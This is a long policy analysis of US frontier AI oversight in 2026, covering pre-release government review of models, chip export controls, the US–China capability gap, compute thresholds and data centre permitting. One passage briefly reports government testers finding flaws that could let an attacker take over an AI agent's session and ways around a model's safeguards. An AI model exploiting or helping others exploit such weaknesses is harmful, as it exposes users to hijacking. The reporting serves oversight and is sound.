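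This reply explains why developers accept testing better than it explains why they delay releases. Letting CAISI examine a model takes little effort, and the developer may get a free security audit. Postponing a launch reduces sales and gives competitors time, and OpenAI made clear that it would have preferred not to wait. Anthropic supports a law that could block its models, but that doesn't mean it consents to an unpublished procedure. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", a motive somewhere between willingness and fear.

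The order's other main project is GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work with the government to find and fix software flaws. A 2015 law protects companies that share information through it from some lawsuits and disclosure rules. The review before release offers no similar legal benefit, and a lab that completes it gets no promise that officials won't intervene later. Commerce forced Fable 5 off the market three days after officials had reportedly approved its launch.

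Whether the review is voluntary depends most on what would happen to a lab that refused. No leading lab is known to have refused since June. Kessler warned Congress that his bureau had tools to restrict the models of labs that skipped the review, which suggests that refusing would be risky. The threat has a weak legal basis, and a company willing to spend months in court might defeat it. But the company would have a model off the market during the case, and a few months is a long time in this industry.

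The review is legally voluntary, but in practice it is close to compulsory for the few companies with the best closed models. These companies wait for permission, which is the main burden of a licence, but they don't get the published criteria, written reasons and right of appeal that normally come with one.

### Could it work any other way?

Defenders of an informal system can cite its speed, since labs release models faster than agencies write regulations. Only three months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public launch of GPT-5.6. Officials can respond quickly to a new danger if they can call a company and ask it to wait two weeks before a release.

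Another argument for private review is that much of what the government knows about offensive hacking is classified. The NSA staff who know it can discuss a model frankly with a lab's engineers in a closed meeting, but could not give the same reasons in a public ruling. A company may also be more candid about a flaw in its model if the conversation stays private.

These are good reasons to keep particular findings secret and to let officials act before every rule is settled, but not to hide the procedure. The White House could publish who conducts the review, how long each stage lasts and how a company becomes a trusted partner without revealing any test questions. The order makes roughly this distinction by separating the classified benchmark from the unclassified framework.

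Informality also works better when officials are well prepared. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) calls June's events "vibe policymaking" and argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risk of frontier models, no agreed process for acting on it, and no institution built to do either. An experienced regulator with a large technical staff can be trusted with a fair amount of discretion. CAISI, with its small budget, is not in that position, and the order gave the main decision to an intelligence agency that rarely explains its decisions in public.

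### Who pays for the secrecy

Early access may be the most valuable thing officials help to distribute under the framework. A bank or security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find flaws in its own systems first and sell services that others cannot yet offer. Nobody has published the list of trusted partners or the criteria for joining it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that an administration with a record of playing companies off against one another, and of retaliating against an AI company, has not earned blind trust. There is no public evidence that officials have used the list to reward friends, but such evidence would be hard to find while the list is secret.

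Secrecy may also favour the biggest labs. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, according to Gold, and the organisations that wrote to the White House think this could entrench the leading labs. Some companies that missed the briefing may not take part because they know too little about what they would be joining.

The argument is weaker for some of these companies. Developers of open models have a grievance about being ignored, but the framework exempts their models, so they can release them while a closed competitor waits. Companies with much less advanced systems will probably never need a review. The disadvantage is greatest for a company building its first closed model near the frontier. It has to plan a launch, and perhaps raise money for it, without knowing whether the government will want 30 days or what it will ask for. The order lets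 such a company ask the government, which helps, but OpenAI can rely on people who have read the rules and been through the process.

A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has no obvious way to challenge them. The order creates no appeal process. Courts usually review only an agency's final decisions, and a telephone request to delay a launch may not count as one. The company would also have to explain why it agreed to the request.

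Labs might be able to challenge this pressure under the First Amendment. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech on the government's behalf, even without a formal order. A lab could argue that a request backed by the threat of export controls is the same kind of coercion. It would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled. It would also be suing the officials who will review its next model, so the labs may be the wrong plaintiffs. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has asked who outside the labs would have standing to bring such cases, in a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

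### What the reviews changed in the models

The best evidence that government testing improves AI products comes from the older agreements, under which CAISI secured improvements without threatening companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other tricks to take control of the session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that CAISI and its British counterpart had found ways around Claude's safeguards, one of which led the company to redesign part of its safeguards.

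Nothing comparable is public for the reviews since June 2026. The request to OpenAI changed when GPT-5.6 launched and who got it first, but led to no known change to the model itself. Anthropic did add a safeguard to Fable 5 that summer, as part of getting the export order lifted. Reviewers may have prompted other fixes in private, and a company would have good reasons not to publicize them.

The framework's design makes deep changes to a model unlikely. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which lets reviewers test nearly the same product the public will use. But by then the developer has finished the expensive training, and 30 days is enough to add a filter or block a type of request but probably too short to rebuild the model. The review can therefore affect safeguards and early customers much more easily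 than what a lab decides to build.

It also does little to slow research, except possibly by limiting the developer's own use of its model. According to the August accounts, employees would have limited access to a model during the review, and Protect Democracy takes this to mean the developer's own employees. A lab that could not use its newest model for a month would lose some of the AI help it now gets with research. But a lab that submits a nearly finished model has usually been using it internally for some time, so most of that benefit would come before the 30 days began.

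## Do chip export controls steer American labs?

The US government had applied export law to AI chips for more than three and a half years before the Commerce Department first applied it to a model. The chip controls target foreign buyers, mainly in China, and put the legal duties on sellers such as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. An American lab can still buy as many chips as it can afford for use in the United States. The controls can affect it only indirectly, by changing how many chips are left for American customers, where it can use computing power abroad, and its lead over Chinese developers.

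### Scores, licences and factories in Taiwan

BIS decides which chips to control mostly by their speed. It takes the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. Since 2023 BIS has also controlled some slower chips that perform well for their size, because a buyer could combine many of them to get the same result.

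A company needs a licence to send a controlled chip to China, and for most of the time since 2022 BIS's default has been to refuse one.

Nvidia's most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, and practically every advanced chip factory uses some. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026.

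### Four years of changing rules

The first controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection between chips and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the base model for R1, which startled American investors in January 2025. BIS had already restricted both chips in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip that was still good at running finished models.

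Of the chip export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to directing American companies. It let close allies buy chips fairly freely and capped sales to most other countries. American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of allies.

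The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which Commerce said "would have stifled American innovation", Just Security reports. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In August it agreed to grant licences if Nvidia and its competitor AMD handed over 15 percent of the revenue from such sales. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose performance score is more than six times the H20's, for a 25 percent share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration turned its share into a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to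 the Chinese military, so these deals weakened the claim that the controls were purely about security.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that BIS still considers H200 sales case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped making them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China last quarter.

### The rules in December 2026

The current rules took effect on November 19. They restore earlier licence requirements for China, the Gulf states and some other countries. They also add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there were passing chips on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

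The new licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies starts at a combined score of 12 million. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips from 2022, while the leading American labs use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked sites. Operators already above it have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words.

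BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Agencies don't usually advertise this, and it suggests that BIS no longer controls its own chip policy.

Congress may soon write some chip export limits into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. In July, lawmakers moved to add three bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The bills gained support in November after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, according to *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026).

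The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give the home governments of suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML 150 days to adopt matching controls. Faisal reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed approved them on December 3. The defence bill has not yet passed.

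### A favour to the labs

The controls mostly benefit American labs. Factories can make only so many advanced chips, so while supplies are short, American companies can buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. In 2025 some senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American customers before selling to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on China, which is consistent with its warnings about AI and also good for its business.

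Officials could turn this benefit into leverage by attaching conditions to it. A lab that wants cheap electricity in Malaysia or a data centre in Abu Dhabi needs permission from BIS or an exemption that BIS can withdraw. Microsoft needed licences to install Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates. Commerce could, for instance, reserve the exemption in the five new countries for companies that submit their models for testing, but for now it asks only for the exporter's report.

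Such a condition would matter most to a company with large plans abroad. A lab could avoid it by building in the United States, if it could get enough electricity there.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

The strongest Chinese models are usually open-weight, so researchers often estimate China's position by comparing open-weight models with closed American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

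The gap was smaller when Kimi came out. It was 64 days if measured to November 4, when Moonshot released the weights, and 52 days if measured to October 23, when customers could first use the model online. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that one index ranked the model that day behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

Other measures show Chinese developers further behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, about as large a gap as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated three months. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The exact figures will have changed since, but the difference between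 public and private results is a reason to suspect that public scores overstate open models' abilities.

In cybersecurity, the ability that has worried Washington most, the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October. The best open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor and found it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Even the longer gap leaves little time to prepare. Later in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

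All of these figures compare models that the public can use. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out, and Chinese labs may have unreleased models too.

### How much of the gap comes from chips?

These estimates do not isolate the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with free access to Nvidia's best chips. But unless Chinese developers would have overtaken the Americans, the controls set them back by at most the gap, which is three to four months on the general indexes and perhaps ten on the least favourable tests.

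Chinese developers feel the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Yet by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. Three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI's averages show the gap widening slightly, but neither series shows China falling far behind as American companies installed more chips.

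According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, finds it "surprising" that closed models' lead didn't grow, given how much more computing power their developers have. He thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, so the real lead may be larger than it looks. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he says it is too simple to claim that China will certainly catch up, because the long-term outcome depends more on who earns enough to keep investing.

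Access to chips isn't enough to put a company near the frontier. Amazon designs its own AI chips and faces no export controls at home, yet on December 3 its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost three months further back than Kimi.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months rather than years. They may limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve more than how good its best model is, and benchmark scores don't measure the capacity to serve customers.

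### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Opponents of regulation often argue that restraining American labs would let China take the lead. If Chinese developers kept improving at their present rate, a complete pause by American labs would eliminate a three-month American lead in three months, and working at half speed would eliminate it in six.

| Size of the lead | Complete pause | Half speed | One-tenth slower |
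|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, general ability) | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, general ability) | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| 6–7 months (Barry, cybersecurity) | 6–7 months | 12–14 months | 5–6 years |

The argument is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against release delays like those of June 2026, which let research continue. If officials held every new American model for 30 days, Raschka's gap would shrink from 93 days to 63 and then stay there, since each later model would also arrive 30 days late. A testing requirement that took a tenth of a lab's effort would reduce the lead more over time, but the lead would still last for years.

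The table probably exaggerates the danger, because Chinese developers learn from published American research and, if Anthropic is right about distillation, from Anthropic's models too. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy and would have to find more results themselves, which is harder than matching known ones.

However, a three-month lead could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because each month would then bring a larger improvement. Losing the lead at that point could be hard to reverse. This is a good reason to be careful about when to slow down, but it also makes a rushing lab's mistakes more harmful.

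### Do the controls buy time?

If chip controls add a few months to the American lead, the government can require a few more months of caution at home without losing that lead. In that sense, export controls and domestic safety rules support each other. But Congress has not passed a frontier AI law in the four years since the first controls, and Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement when the best Chinese model was about four months behind.

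Nvidia has long argued that the controls don't help. Huang called them a failure in May 2025, saying that they cost American companies sales and pushed China to develop its own chips. On this view, Washington is better off if Chinese developers depend on American hardware. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. The columnist Todd Tiahrt made a similar case in November, urging Congress to leave the provisions out to avoid harming the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

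Huang's position had shifted by the time he testified to the Senate on December 3. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act and the Overwatch Act, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and that Huang now said he supported it. Huang also acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, although he had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia expanded its export-control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). It will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its chips for government audits.

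Supporters of the controls reply that smuggling and remote access are reasons to enforce the rules better. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Beijing was also trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow. Selling China more chips would probably not have changed that goal.

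Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in its argument, but the argument is partly plausible. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, and those sales will help Huawei improve. Huawei would benefit mostly in later years, while the controls restrict Chinese developers now. The controls should therefore appeal more to someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within two or three years than to someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

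## Could oversight of computing power limit training?

Export controls restrict where chips can go, but they don't limit what an American lab can train on chips at home. Proposals to oversee training itself usually start with chips too, because officials can track them more easily than anything else a lab needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard version of this argument, comparing computing power, or compute, with the data, algorithms and skilled people that also go into a model.

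The paper identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that draw huge amounts of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to provide it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies make the hardware. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the best AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when the paper came out.

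The claim that large computing sites are detectable has held up well. Epoch AI tracks large data centres from satellite images and permit records. The biggest on its list, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $35 billion. If a research group can find such a site from public records, the Commerce Department can too. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

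Sastry and colleagues want some oversight of training because a finished model is much harder to contain. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and hackers could steal the weights. Their paper describes measures governments could take but doesn't recommend all of them. Its authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which would be desirable.

### Counting to 10^26

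Most compute rules apply above 10^26 operations. One way to estimate a model's total is from its size and the amount of text it learned from. A model's parameters are the values that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about 6 times the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D). For a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

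6 × N × D = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta disclosed both numbers for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

The other way is to start with the hardware. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40 percent of that speed. With 100,000 chips:

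100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The New Carlisle site has about seven times as much computing power, so it could do the same work in roughly four days if Anthropic used it for nothing else.

Outsiders rarely have the numbers for either method. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates for models with known compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is good enough for studying trends, but a regulator would need the company's own records to tell whether a model near the threshold had crossed it. If the estimate is 8 × 10^25 operations, for example, a 2.2-fold error in either direction means the true figure could be as low as 3.6 × 10^25 or as high as 1.8 × 10^26.

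### Who could do what today

Governments could use compute to oversee training in several ways. The table lists the main ones from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What officials would get | Who has the authority in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Notice of large training runs and clusters | The Commerce Department, for as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The names of those who rent large amounts of compute | Commerce for foreign customers, nobody for American ones |
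| Location verification | The whereabouts of exported chips | Commerce, through conditions on export licences |
| Caps or licences for large runs | Power to stop a run before it starts | Nobody, without a new law |

#### Reporting

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order also covered large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold for clusters as 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The 100,000 chips in the calculation above would be right at the threshold for computing speed.

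Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information on advanced AI models and computing clusters (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024). In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, according to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

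Reporting gives officials time to prepare, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model. If Biden's reporting requirement had survived, Anthropic would probably have had to tell the Commerce Department about Mythos while still training it, and agencies might have had months to prepare for a model with its hacking abilities. Reporting takes labs little effort because they already keep these records. Because Biden relied on an existing statute, another president could reinstate the requirement without waiting for Congress.

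Officials would have to rely on companies to report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the governments it examined had an independent technical way to check reported compute. This weakness is a bigger problem for a secret project than for a lab like OpenAI, where many employees, and probably the company that owns the chips, would have to stay silent about a false report.

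#### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud partners own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator could therefore learn about most large training runs from a few companies.

On the last full day of his first term, in January 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden added a requirement that the companies report foreigners who trained large AI models. Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 but appears not to have finalized it. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers, which cover dealings with foreigners but give Commerce no general right to information about American customers.

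Identity checks might expose a foreign developer that rents chips through a front company. They would reveal little about the leading American labs, since a provider like Microsoft already knows that its customer is OpenAI. Officials would want to know how OpenAI uses the chips. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is often enough to suspect a big training run. But it usually can't read the customer's code and has promised not to try. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring workloads in ways that protect trade secrets, though they warn that some of these methods still need basic research.

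Cloud providers may also have a conflict of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so a provider that reported a customer could reduce the value of its own investment. Google and Meta also train frontier models on their own chips, so they would be monitoring themselves.

Cutting off a lab's access to cloud computing would be a far stronger measure than checking its identity. Hegseth's attempted boycott of Anthropic might have cut off the company's access, but no statute supported it.

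#### Location verification

The current draft of the Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills headed for the defence bill, would let companies track exported chips through facility inspections, written attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Location signals are the hardest of these options to fool. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. A smuggler could delay the reply, which would make the chip look further away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster.

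The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment on his account. But Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud firms to use tracking software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

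The bill wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where a leading lab's clusters are easy to find without tracking. Domestic tracking would matter more if Congress limited training, because officials would then need to find unreported clusters. But it would show them only where a chip was, not what it was computing.

#### Caps and licences

A cap would prohibit training runs above a certain size, while licensing would allow them with approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for licensing, on the grounds that only a few companies can do frontier runs and they do them once or twice a year. It also suggests selling the latest chips only to companies that take part. This would give labs some reason to comply before anyone went to court, since a lab without new chips soon falls behind.

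People who favour caps disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a fixed limit. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, about 20 times the strictest limit. The loosest limit would permit every training run whose size is publicly known.

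Some researchers want to build enforcement into the hardware, for instance by making chips that run a very large job only if several parties approve it. Sastry and colleagues describe this as a possibility to explore. Replacing the millions of chips already in use would also take years.

No statute lets an agency license or cap training runs. A president who tried to do so by executive order would face the objection that defeated Truman in the steel seizure case, that Congress had not authorised the action. To overcome it, he would have to interpret export or defence procurement law broadly enough to cover work a company does for itself in the United States.

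### How many models are above the line?

When Biden signed his order, the 10^26 threshold was about five times the computing power used to train GPT-4, and no known model had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The same report projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The projection dates from May 2025 and covers only notable models that are publicly known. An actual count would be difficult because the biggest labs have stopped publishing how much computing power they use for training.

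*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier model from two years ago used about 4 percent of the compute of one today. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though others may be larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure.

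If these forecasts are roughly right, a rule written for a few companies would soon cover dozens of models that are no longer remarkable. That wouldn't matter much if the rule only required a short report on each model, but CAISI could not test 100 models a year with its current staff.

Congress could let an agency raise the threshold regularly, or define it relative to the largest model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a rule applying to models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover about 15 models a year, a number that stays fairly stable. The drawback of a relative threshold is that a company would need to know how much compute its rivals had used. If a lab kept the largest training run secret, nobody else could tell what the threshold was.

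### Getting more from less training

A more serious problem is that a dangerous model could stay under the threshold. Developers keep finding better algorithms, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

Reinforcement learning has made it harder to limit training by overseeing computing power. Until about 2024, developers spent roughly a hundred times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than on the post-training that follows. They then found ways to make models practise long chains of reasoning during post-training and to reward the chains that reached correct answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the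 new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025 puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, an estimate it labels low-precision. If that is roughly right, GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, would have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's reporting rule.

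The dip in training compute may have been temporary, since Epoch AI expected growth to resume with GPT-6. It happened because OpenAI was under pressure to release a better model quickly and post-training a smaller one was the fastest way to do it, not because OpenAI was trying to avoid regulation.

Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model think longer or attempt a problem many times. Oxford researcher Toby Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare this with reinforcement learning. He found that matching the improvement from 100 times more compute at the time of use typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. He concludes that most future gains from this approach will require models to do much more work per answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold counts training compute, and none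 creates an obligation based on compute at the time of use.

The extra computation still requires chips, however. A user who needs a hundred times as much compute for each answer will get a large bill, and a cloud provider would notice thousands of such users. Ord's finding therefore weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for overseeing compute in general. It suggests that regulators should pay attention to who controls the largest stocks of chips, whatever they use them for.

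A cap on training runs would also not cover experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, far more than any single training run cost. A lab that hit the cap could put more of its research budget into finding better algorithms, which would let it train more capable models within the cap.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out.

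Trump's June 2026 order avoids these problems by defining covered models through a classified test of their hacking abilities. But officials can run that test only after a model has been built, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Training compute seems a reasonable way to choose which projects to examine early, but it is a poor way to determine which models are dangerous and an even worse way to determine which are safe.

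### Land, permits and electricity

Governments have more established powers over the buildings that house the chips. Cities and counties control zoning, states issue environmental permits and regulate utilities, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the interstate grid. Officials have used these powers far more often than any of the tools above, though seldom out of concern about AI models.

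By October 2026 nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The United States has about 39,000 towns, cities and counties, so developers still have many places to build. But some places matter much more than others. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the country, voted in November to pause approvals of new data centres and their substations for 12 months (Cornfield, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, 2026).

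These pauses tend to be narrow. *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium* (Dorsainvil, 2026) describes a one-year halt in Florida on new "hyperscale" AI centres while officials draft rules. *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban* (Gellman, 2026) reports that the Maryland county's pause exempts expansions of existing sites, so a company that already has a site there can keep adding chips.

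States have been more hesitant. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton 2026) found that governors and lawmakers elsewhere were reluctant to follow New York's example and pause data centres. A month later, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed states where a pause could come next, including Arizona and Ohio.

Outright refusals have often led companies to change their plans instead of giving up:

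- In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large complex that reporters had linked to Amazon. Annexation would have given it city water. The developer redesigned the cooling system to use much less water and carried on outside the city limits.
- In November 2024 the federal energy commission rejected a plan to increase the power that an Amazon data centre took directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, from 300 to 480 megawatts. The commission's majority was not convinced that the special arrangement was necessary. Seven months later Amazon and the plant's owner announced a new deal for 1,920 megawatts, delivered over the grid.

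xAI's site in Memphis is the most relevant case for frontier training. The company couldn't get enough grid power quickly, so in 2024 it brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need one. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. By then xAI had already used the site to train Grok 3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations. Officials had a legal means of delaying the largest training run in the world and didn't use it.

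### Slowing construction and steering its use

Local pauses have not yet visibly affected the total supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing fleet grew from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9 during 2025. These numbers mostly reflect sites that officials approved before the recent pauses, so any effect would take a year or two to appear.

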